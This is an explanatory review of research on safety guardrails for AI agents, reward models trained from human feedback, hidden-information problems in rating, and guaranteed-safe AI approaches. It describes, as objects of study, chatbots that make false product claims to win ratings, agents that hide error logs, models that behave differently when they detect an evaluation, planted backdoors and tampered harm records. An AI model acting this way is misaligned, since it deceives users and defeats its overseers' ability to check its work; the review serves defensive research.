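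In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success was 5.5 points lower when the forecasting tool was available, even though it never used the tool. The drop may be due to chance or to the mention of the tool in the agent's instructions. Since safe success can change this much without any forecasts, the only clear result in the household tasks is Gemini's gain of 12.6 points with the gate.

The gate increased the average number of tokens per task 6.3-fold in digital workflows, from about 135,000 to 850,000, and 3.2-fold in household tasks. Most of this increase comes from repeatedly sending long histories and rules to a large model. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a small network that compresses the run into a fixed-size latent and predicts the next latent. It takes 25 milliseconds per check and intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 per cent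 of unsafe long runs. However, much of its ability to predict hazards comes from labels. During training, steps shortly before a labelled hazard count as partly hazardous, much as a safety critic spreads risk backwards from a failure.

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven forecasters on recorded runs, asking each whether an action up to six steps ahead would be risky. Several flagged a much smaller share of the risky actions when forecasting more than one step ahead, without a similar drop in overall accuracy. As with the images of heating wax, most cases were harmless, so a forecaster could score well on accuracy by rarely predicting danger. The decline wasn't steady for every model, and it was comparatively small for Qwen-AgentWorld, which its developers trained to simulate agents' environments.

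Part of this difficulty comes from the way the test works. To predict whether the fifth action will be risky, a forecaster has to guess what the agent will do before it, and several continuations may be plausible. A guardrail doesn't always need to guess the agent's later actions. For example, replacing the system's Python breaks other services whatever the agent does next.

### What corrupted forecasts reveal

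Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the gate's forecasts in five ways. With Qwen as the agent, replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the digital safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered completion from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains can persist without informative forecasts. This is true of the explanations, but four of the five corruptions kept the gate's original verdict on whether to allow each action. Those four mainly show that agents need good explanations to finish their work.

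The fifth reversed the verdict as well, so the gate allowed the actions it had predicted to be risky and blocked those it had predicted to be safe. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. GLM scored 87.4 for safety and 19.8 for completion, and Gemini scored 100 and 4.7. Most proposed actions are safe, so a reversed gate blocks nearly all of them and leaves the agent few chances to break a rule.

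A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail's forecasts are good. Researchers also need to report task completion on the same tasks, and ideally compare the guardrail with one that blocks the same number of actions at random. SafePred's agent completed more tasks than the unguarded one. Vanguard left completion unchanged on AgentDojo, but its most striking result, on LPS-Bench, has no check on task completion.

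Accurate forecasts don't guarantee safety either. Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasts with the results of running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with ordinary forecasts to 82.4, but Qwen's and GLM's hardly changed. Knowing exactly what one action does may not help if the agent goes wrong several actions later.

In one household run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this and advised switching the strip off first, but the simulated strip couldn't be switched off. The agent proposed pouring again. The forecast still described the strip as live but put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check. The gate's advice depended on an impossible fix, much as robots' world models sometimes predict impossible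 escapes.

### Do these studies conflict?

Both SafePred and Zhao and colleagues' gate made agents safer in digital tasks. The gain was much larger for SafePred on WASP, but the unguarded agent broke the rules in almost half of those tasks, and rules without forecasts prevented most of the violations.

The results differ more on task completion, which rose with SafePred but mostly stayed level or fell with the gate. SafePred's agent was an older model that completed only 22 per cent of OS-Harm tasks by itself, so it could benefit from a stronger model's advice. Zhao and colleagues' agents already had completion scores of 84 to 90 on digital tasks, and each usually got advice from a copy of itself. But a different adviser doesn't always help more. Qwen's safety score rose by only 2.7 points with Gemini as the forecaster and 3.7 with DeepSeek, compared with 8.3 when Qwen made its own forecasts.

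In Janus, one model learned both to forecast and to use its forecasts. Zhao and colleagues tested only forecasters and agents without this joint training. Their mixed results fit Xiong and colleagues' finding that separately trained parts work badly together. Running Zhao and colleagues' tests on Vanguard would show whether joint training solves the problem, but nobody has done so yet.

All three studies leave doubts about distant harm. SafePred's evidence comes from three tasks, Vanguard is much weaker early in a run, and Zhao and colleagues' forecasters often missed risks several steps ahead. Theory also predicts trouble with distant harm, since errors build up with every step.

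### Calculating the probability of harm from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) takes a more formal approach, replacing the language model's forecast with a calculation. Its monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, learns how an agent usually behaves and computes how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state. Experts define the unsafe state and choose a few yes-or-no questions that describe any situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, but nobody has to label runs as safe or unsafe.

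Software turns recorded runs into sequences of answers and counts how often each combination follows another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The method adds one to the count of each change that the experts consider possible, so that it doesn't treat every unseen change as impossible.

Suppose it is unsafe to leave a lit stove unattended for ten minutes. When the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen, it switches the stove off in 30 per cent of steps, leaves the room in 10 per cent and stays in 60 per cent. Once outside, it either returns or stays away too long, with equal probability. If u is the probability of eventual harm from inside the kitchen and v the probability from outside, and switching off the stove ends the danger, then

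u = 0.6u + 0.1v and v = 0.5u + 0.5

The solution is u = 0.14 and v = 0.57. A monitor that requires a 90 per cent chance of staying safe would intervene while the agent was still in the kitchen, whereas one that requires 70 per cent would wait until the agent left. For larger chains, a model checker does this calculation. It is a program that computes whether a model satisfies a formal rule, or the probability that it does.

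Like reachability analysis, ProbGuard works backwards from harm. But reachability analysis assumes that the system will take the best action available, whereas ProbGuard relies on what the agent has usually done. It estimates whether this particular agent will cause harm, so a developer who changes the agent needs new recordings.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or warned it and let it reconsider. For comparison, the last column below gives the calculated share of unsafe runs that would remain if enough runs were cancelled at random, before they began, to produce the same completion rate.

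| Response and required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Unsafe runs with random cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Stop below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% | 32.7% |

ProbGuard did better than random cancelling at every setting, so its predictions are informative. But the strictest setting prevented most harm largely because it stopped most of the agent's work. Warning the agent let it do far more of the work and still cut unsafe runs by about two-thirds.

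In simulated driving, the monitor warned of violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead when it required a 70 per cent chance of staying safe, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At 50 per cent, it raised false alarms in three-quarters of the safe runs. At 30 per cent, it raised none and still warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, although in one scenario the warning came only a hundredth of a second before the violation.

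Wang, Poskitt and colleagues recorded only 30 runs per task or driving scenario. They calculate that estimating the probability of a driving violation to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes between 185 and 1,016 runs. More runs would not help if the experts' questions left something out. A chain that doesn't record which services depend on the system's Python can't predict that an upgrade will break them, whereas a language model may have learned about these dependencies from its general training.

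## Should human raters judge an AI's output or its consequences?

Guardrails forecast consequences while an agent is running. Developers face a similar choice earlier, when they use people's ratings to train the model and must decide whether raters should judge its outputs or their consequences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which they then use to train the chatbot. The raters normally see only the answers, so they have to guess what would happen if somebody acted on them.

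### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model gives each answer a score R. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 73 per cent. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices with the same logarithmic loss used for a harm classifier.

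When a reward model is trained on comparisons, only the differences between its scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The model can therefore rank two answers to a dangerous question without indicating whether either is acceptable. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by training a separate cost model for harm. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

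The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels were used in an extra loss that makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, because it is small when harmful answers have a cost above zero and harmless ones have a cost below zero. For a harmful answer, this loss is 0.13 if the cost is 2 and 2.13 if the cost is −2.

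Dai and colleagues then trained a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. As in SafeDreamer, the weight on cost rises when the average exceeds the limit. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. A model can still meet a limit on the average while giving some bad answers, since nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that tighten this limit, including one that replaces it with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee.

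Both models are examples of direct learning. A rater who marks a piece of medical advice as safe has implicitly predicted what a patient would do with it, but only the verdict enters the data. If the prediction is wrong, the model learns the wrong verdict. The crowdworkers also labelled the test answers, so the 2.45 per cent measures how often the answers looked harmful to them. Their agreement with one another was 66.5 per cent on safety and only 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

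### Training against an imperfect score

A few wrong verdicts might seem harmless, but training searches for high scores, and some of the highest may be mistakes. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a chatbot gives one of three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly but overrates the rare third one, perhaps because of its confident tone. Training changes how often the chatbot gives each answer according to the rule

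new share ∝ old share × e^(score/T)

where a smaller T means stronger optimisation.

| Training | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Overrated answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate (T = 0.1) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong (T = 0.02) | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training helps because it mostly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one, but strong training leads the AI to the mistake. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see no reason to stop.

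Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in 2023, although, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, their measure of "true" quality was another reward model standing in for people. *Better Call Reward* (2026) instead compared the score with correct answers, in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. On 320 questions answered before and after training, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only four. Its answers after training were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon.

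A flawed score doesn't always lead to this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no damage, because it still ranks them correctly. Errors matter most among the answers that training favours. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports simulations in which a reward model that ranked the best 10 per cent of answers correctly but misjudged the rest was nearly as good as a perfect one at moderate levels of optimisation.

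Developers can collect new ratings as the chatbot changes and retrain the reward model on them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline, but the gains shrink with each round. Retraining also can't correct an error that the raters keep making, such as believing a false claim they can't check.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove that error by showing raters a simulated outcome. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a world model simulates what the user does with the advice and how it turns out. The rater sees this before judging the conversation, and so judges the result instead of having to predict it, like the person who labelled spilt sweets for the robot arm.

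They tested the method on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and prefers to pay less. The chatbot can see a table of three products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one gives a utility of 0.77.

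For each task, the researchers collected preferences on 11,000 pairs of conversations, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the world model. Under ordinary feedback, it chose between the two conversations as soon as they ended. With hindsight, it learned whether the purchase met the requirement before choosing.

Under ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. A Llama-2-7B chatbot trained this way ended with a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true utility of −0.71. Since no customer can score below −1, at least 71 per cent must have bought something unsuitable. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

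With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18, a large improvement though not much better than the 0 customers would get by buying nothing. The restaurant and course tasks, which used Llama-3-8B, showed the same pattern. The effect also carried over to other subjects. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after ordinary feedback on the shopping task and 0.50 after hindsight feedback.

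The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots. Participants rated the service, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| Measure | Trained on ordinary feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
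| Satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome are almost identical, so a developer could not have told from them that one chatbot was misleading its customers. The differences in the other rows are far too large to be due to chance variation among participants. But the study covered only ten shopping scenarios with replies generated in advance, so it is stronger evidence about those replies than about chatbots in general.

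### Can an assistant exploit the simulator?

Simulated outcomes will sometimes be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do less damage than a rater's own because the assistant's answer can't influence them. A rater's forecast depends on what the assistant said, so a false claim about a television leads the rater to predict a better outcome and give a higher rating. The claim doesn't affect the simulator's forecast, provided that developers give the simulator only the customer's decision and not the conversation.

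Suppose the simulator is wrong about one television in ten, at random. With ordinary feedback, a false claim raises the rating whenever the rater believes it, but with hindsight feedback the same claim lowers the rating nine times out of ten.

The argument is sound but limited, because an assistant that can't change the simulator's errors may still learn to exploit them. If the simulator always treats one cheap brand as having 8K resolution, training will reward the chatbot for steering customers towards that brand. Errors in robots' world models similarly led reachability computations to find impossible escapes. An optimiser can exploit consistent errors more easily than random ones, which mostly add noise.

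The rater still sees the conversation. The mathematical argument assumes the customer's preferences are fixed, but a persuasive chatbot might convince people that they never needed 8K resolution and leave them happy with an unsuitable television.

Another assumption concerns how far ahead the simulation runs. The researchers prove that if it covers N steps, the error from ignoring everything later is at most

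γ^(N+1) × (range of possible rewards)/(1 − γ)

where γ discounts each step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 3.1 for ten steps and 0.05 for fifty. However, it covers only what the simulation leaves out, not mistakes in the steps it includes, and those build up as the simulation gets longer. A developer who extends the simulation reduces one error and may increase the other.

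The shopping task avoids most of this difficulty because a table lists whether a television has 8K resolution, and one step is enough to reveal it. The effects of medical or career advice, however, unfold over years and depend on many things that no simulator includes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages.

A simulated outcome can also show too little even when it is correct. In one reported failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The simulated outcome showed that the purchase met the requirement but included nothing about the cheaper dishwasher, so the rater had no reason to object. A simulation that showed the features of all three products would expose the omission.

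The evidence that a language model can stand in for human raters is fairly weak. Its preferences matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, but that result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 75 per cent. The chatbots are also small and date from 2023 and 2024. A current model would probably simulate outcomes better, but it might also mislead people more subtly, and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

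### Judging imagined drives

Robotics researchers had already asked people to judge simulated behaviour, mainly so that a robot could learn what is dangerous without doing it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ReQueST, which trains a world model on unrated recordings. The program then generates sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

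ReQueST chooses four kinds of sequences: those for which several reward models predict different rewards, those that differ most from earlier sequences, those with the lowest predicted reward, and those with the highest. The highest-reward sequences directly guard against over-optimisation, because a person sees overrated behaviour before the robot tries it.

In a navigation test with a trap, ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained on behaviour from the real environment identified none, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. The test strongly favoured ReQueST. The agent trained in the corner opposite the trap, so ordinary behaviour rarely reached the trap, whereas ReQueST could query any position on the map. A program that knew the true rewards also took the place of the human rater.

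Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, used real people. Their method, DROPJ, learns a world model of a car-racing game from 600 recorded drives. Someone then drives inside the simulation for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The program cuts these simulated drives into short clips and shows them in pairs. A rater marks each clip as safe or unsafe and, if both are safe, chooses the better one.

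Preferences based on safety count more than other preferences. The reward model is trained to prefer a safe clip to an unsafe one with 100 per cent probability, but to prefer the better of two safe clips with only 75 per cent probability. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 75 per cent corresponds to a score difference of 1.1. No finite difference reaches 100 per cent, so training keeps pushing the scores of safe and unsafe clips further apart. A planner then uses the world model and the reward model to drive the car.

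With 500 comparisons, DROPJ earned an average return of 2,097 and kept the car off the grass. When every preference counted equally, the return was 2,423, but the car spent 6.3 per cent of its time on the grass. Giving reasons added less than a second to each comparison. DROPJ also required much less waiting than ReQueST, which took over three minutes to compute each clip on the researchers' machine.

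A second rater disagreed with the original one on 2 per cent of comparisons that involved an unsafe clip and 23 per cent of the others. People evidently find it easier to say whether a car is on the grass than which of two safe drives is better. The answers about unsafe clips also need to be more accurate. The method still worked when the researchers corrupted 60 per cent of the answers about safe clips, but it began to fail when more than about 10 per cent of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

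Performance also depended on the simulation. DROPJ still drove fairly well with a world model learned from 25 recorded drives, but its performance collapsed with one learned from ten. Raters could skip clips with obvious glitches, but they had no way to spot an inaccurate clip that looked realistic.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even without a simulator, raters often see a misleadingly small part of what an AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that installs software while a person rates it from a log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log could mean that an installation failed and the agent hid the error, or that the agent never tried. A trusting rater prefers an empty log to one with an error in it, so the agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

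Suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. Some programs install silently when all goes well, and a rater who takes that silence as a sign of laziness will teach the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

They prove that when RLHF leads to a worse agent because raters have partial information, at least one of these problems must be present. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the result to agents whose raters have no time to read a whole run. It states the result in terms of evaluation error, which is the score an agent appears to deserve minus the score it deserves. Suppose the best agent deserves 10 but appears to deserve 9, an error of −1. If RLHF prefers a worse agent, that agent must appear to deserve more than 9 while deserving less than 10. Its error is therefore higher than −1,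 so raters must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best agent.

To correct for what raters can't see, developers would need to know what a rater believes on seeing each possible log, and even that may not be enough. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, comparisons of logs reveal only the average value of the two cases. In four small tests with simulated raters, ordinary RLHF always chose the wrong behaviour. A version that took the raters' beliefs into account chose correctly in three, but Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three to luck.

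### Learning what people would believe

One could instead ask the AI system what the raters missed, but it is difficult to train it to answer truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with a vault that protects a diamond. A world model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The videos may be identical, but the model must somehow represent the theft to correctly predict what the camera will show after it.

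Suppose developers add a component, the reporter, that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. A reporter that translates what the model represents into human terms would do just as well in this training as one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers in every training case because people were right in all of them, and they differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people.

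A reporter trained on human labels can learn either to report what is true or to imitate what people would conclude. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish between the two, and mistaken labels favour imitation, because a reporter that imitates people also reproduces their mistakes. This limit applies generally to learning from human judgements, whether of outputs or of consequences. A reward model can also learn either what is true or what people would conclude, and its training data contain only people's conclusions.

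Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually will. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the model's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses that state only as a source of random numbers for choosing among the situations a person would consider possible. Experiments are somewhat more encouraging. For example, probes found information about harmful outcomes inside Qwen2.5-7B, but researchers could check those probes only because people already knew which outcomes were harmful.

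Simulated outcomes can still help when the simulator and the assistant are the same model. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with ordinary feedback. The small simulator was less accurate, but its training had not rewarded it for pleasing raters. That would change if developers trained the simulator and the assistant together on the same ratings, because overly optimistic forecasts would then be rewarded as much as false claims.

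Keeping the simulator separate doesn't solve the problem of the vault. If the simulator predicts only what a user will notice, it will show raters a satisfied customer but not the security hole in the customer's new software, and they will approve. The television test worked because the simulated outcome included the fact that mattered. In the software case, somebody would need a reporter they could trust to extract the fact about the security hole from the simulator's internal state.

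## How strong a guarantee can each approach give?

Testers, like raters, see only part of what a system can do, so a system that passes every test may still fail on an untested case. Statistical methods can bound how often this happens, but only under assumptions that often don't hold in safety work. A proof about a model of the world also covers untested cases, as long as the model includes them.

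### What a clean test record supports

If a system fails in a share p of cases, its chance of passing all N independent tests is (1 − p)^N. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is smaller for any higher failure rate. After a million tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about three in a million.

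Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. The inference is only probable because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without one. Ruling out that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence takes three million miles without a failure. The distances become impractical for rare and serious harm. To show with the same confidence that a car causes less than one death per 100 million miles, a developer needs 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would take 30 years to cover that distance, and the software would change many times before they finished.

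The tests also have to be independent. If a developer makes a million prompts by rewording 1,000 requests, and the system nearly always treats the rewordings alike, the prompts provide little more evidence than 1,000 tests would, and the bound is about three in 1,000.

New cases must also arrive in the same way as the test cases, and an attacker deliberately violates this condition. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past a filter. A million random tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing every such prompt, in which case the developer correctly reports a failure rate below three in a million. An attacker whose program tries 30 million prompts has a 95 per cent chance of finding one, and can then reuse it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

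Conditions can also change without an attacker. Human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, which would make the earlier miles a poor guide to later safety. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI should assume that conditions will shift, because the AI will help to change them. A system may also behave differently whenever it detects a test, in which case more tests of the same kind reveal nothing about its behaviour in use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour.

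These limits matter most for direct learning, because almost all the evidence that a harm classifier is reliable comes from its test results. Conformal calibration gives the classifier a stated miss rate, but only for new cases that resemble the held-out ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two further arguments against relying on tests alone. First, somebody could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behaviour, and cryptographic methods can make it practically impossible to find for anyone who doesn't know the trigger. Second, developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new system, which tempts them to skip some. They could reuse a good specification and good proof tools. Dalrymple and colleagues don't propose to abandon testing, which is cheaper and available now. They cite bridges as a precedent for adding theory. About a quarter of those built in the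 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers understood the theory better. Better materials and regular inspection presumably helped as well.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an alternative called guaranteed safe AI. It covers any system that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee derived from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

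The world model must predict every effect of the AI's output that matters to the specification. Where the modellers are unsure, it should represent their uncertainty as probabilities or, when nobody can justify a probability, as a range of possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a range of possibilities for people, whose behaviour is too complicated to predict. The model lists the actions a person might take, and the verifier checks the specification for each of them, much as reachability analysis checks every disturbance within a bound.

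The specification must define what is unacceptable, including how much risk is tolerable, in terms that the model contains. The system must also be able to satisfy it completely. If the instruction is to make people ever better off, a powerful optimiser can always score higher, so it will keep looking for ways to do so, including bad ones. With a limit of one collision in a million trips, the system has nothing more to gain once it meets the limit.

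The verifier must then show that the system meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only the top three levels strong enough.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative assurance |
| 1–2 | Results of improvised tests, or of a standard set |
| 3–5 | Results of automated searches for failures |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
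| 8 | A search with a known limit on what it has left uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | An upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Even at level 10, the system is only guaranteed to satisfy the specification *according to the world model*, so the guarantee would be worthless if the model had a wrong braking figure.

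The guarantee also has to allow for the model's errors, which build up with every step. If the chance of a wrong prediction is at most one in a million at each step, a system proved safe in the model for 1,000 steps has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of staying safe over those steps in the real world.

A proof can't establish the model's error rate. That requires comparing the model's predictions with what happens, so the limits of testing apply here too. Supporting an error rate of one in a million takes about three million correct predictions in a row. These are much easier to collect than accident-free miles, because a wrong prediction need not hurt anybody. A robot that checks 20 predictions a second reaches three million in less than two days. However, successive predictions are far from independent, and testing for two days in a warehouse doesn't show how well the model works in a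 hospital.

A model can also be easier to get right than the system it is used to check. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Suppose a developer wants to be sure that a chess program can't lose within ten moves. Human opponents can try thousands of openings and still miss the one that beats it, whereas a proof from the rules covers every reply an opponent could make. For problems like this, derivation removes the attacker's advantage. It is much less clear that this would work for a chatbot, because a model of its surroundings would have to include the people who talk to it.

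### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

The guarantee is more useful if it doesn't depend on one model being correct. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes a guardrail that weights competing theories of the world and updates the weights with Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. The guardrail allows an action only if every theory that is still plausible predicts a low probability of harm.

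To decide which theories are plausible, the program ranks them by weight. A theory stays in the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let δ be the chance of error that the developer will accept. If α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every proposed action,

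true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted by any plausible theory

The bound mainly assumes that the true theory is on the list with an initial weight above zero, and that the program computes the weights exactly. The observations need not be independent, so the bound can still hold when conditions change if one of the theories describes how they change.

Suppose a car enters a road that may be dry, wet or icy. If it keeps its speed, the chance of a collision is 0.1 per cent on a dry road, 4 per cent on a wet one and 60 per cent on ice. The three theories, one for each road condition, start with equal weights. The developer accepts a δ of 10 per cent, so α must be below 0.1 × 1/3, or 1/30. The developer sets α to 0.03 and blocks any action with a risk above 5 per cent. The weights change as the car measures its grip.

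| Evidence so far | Weights (dry / wet / icy) | Weighted average risk | Highest plausible risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% / 33% / 33% | 21.4% | 60% | Slow down |
| A few measurements | 75% / 20% / 5% | 3.9% | 60% | Slow down |
| More measurements | 90% / 8% / 2% | 1.6% | 4% | Keep speed |

In the second row, a guardrail that used the average would let the car keep its speed despite a 5 per cent chance that the road is icy. The cautious guardrail allows this only once the chance of ice falls below 3 per cent.

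The 10 per cent allows for misleading evidence. If the road is icy, a few measurements may by chance look like those from a dry road and lower the weight of the icy theory. But one divided by the true theory's weight never rises on average. It starts at 3, so the chance that it ever reaches 30 is at most 3 in 30, or 10 per cent. The probability that the true theory keeps a weight above 1/30, and so stays in the plausible set, is therefore at least 90 per cent.

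The method gets harder to use as the list grows. With a million equally likely theories and the same δ, α must be below one in ten million, so a theory that the evidence has almost ruled out can still block an action. A shorter list is more likely to omit the true theory, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to limit this overcaution, and that an agent might learn to exploit errors in approximate weights.

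Their experiment shows the problem on a small scale. An agent chose among ten levers on a machine, whose average payouts depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, giving 1,024 possible combinations. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, so seeking higher rewards also raised the risk of harm. With a very small α, the guardrail refused almost every action. With a moderate α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the predictions. If the initial weights are equal, the theorem gives no guarantee here unless α is below 1/1,024.

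Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10 per cent risk per action. If an agent takes 25 actions that each carry that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 per cent. A developer who wants a guarantee for a whole deployment must therefore set a much stricter limit on each action.

The cautious guardrail helps when harm labels come from records that could be tampered with. As long as the recording works, a theory that predicts real harm and another that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well, so a system trained on the records might learn either. If α is small enough, the guardrail is very likely to keep both theories. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that tampering counts as harm under the theory of real harm.

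### Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is trying to build a working version of this idea. Its Scientist AI is a proposed guardrail with no goals of its own. It is built around a Predictor, a neural network trained to estimate how probable a statement is given the evidence.

In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues set out a formal argument for the Predictor's safety, which depends on how the Predictor is trained. Software first rewrites ordinary text as a record of who said what, so that "the vault is secure" becomes "the guard wrote that the vault is secure". The claim that the vault is secure becomes a separate, unobserved statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability to help explain what the guard wrote. This is meant to keep the Predictor from just imitating what people would say, although Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it only partly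 solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

The training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers, so it can learn to forecast those consequences but has no incentive to bring them about. A separate program withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much.

Their main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

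Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised Predictors that have similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were a million, the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

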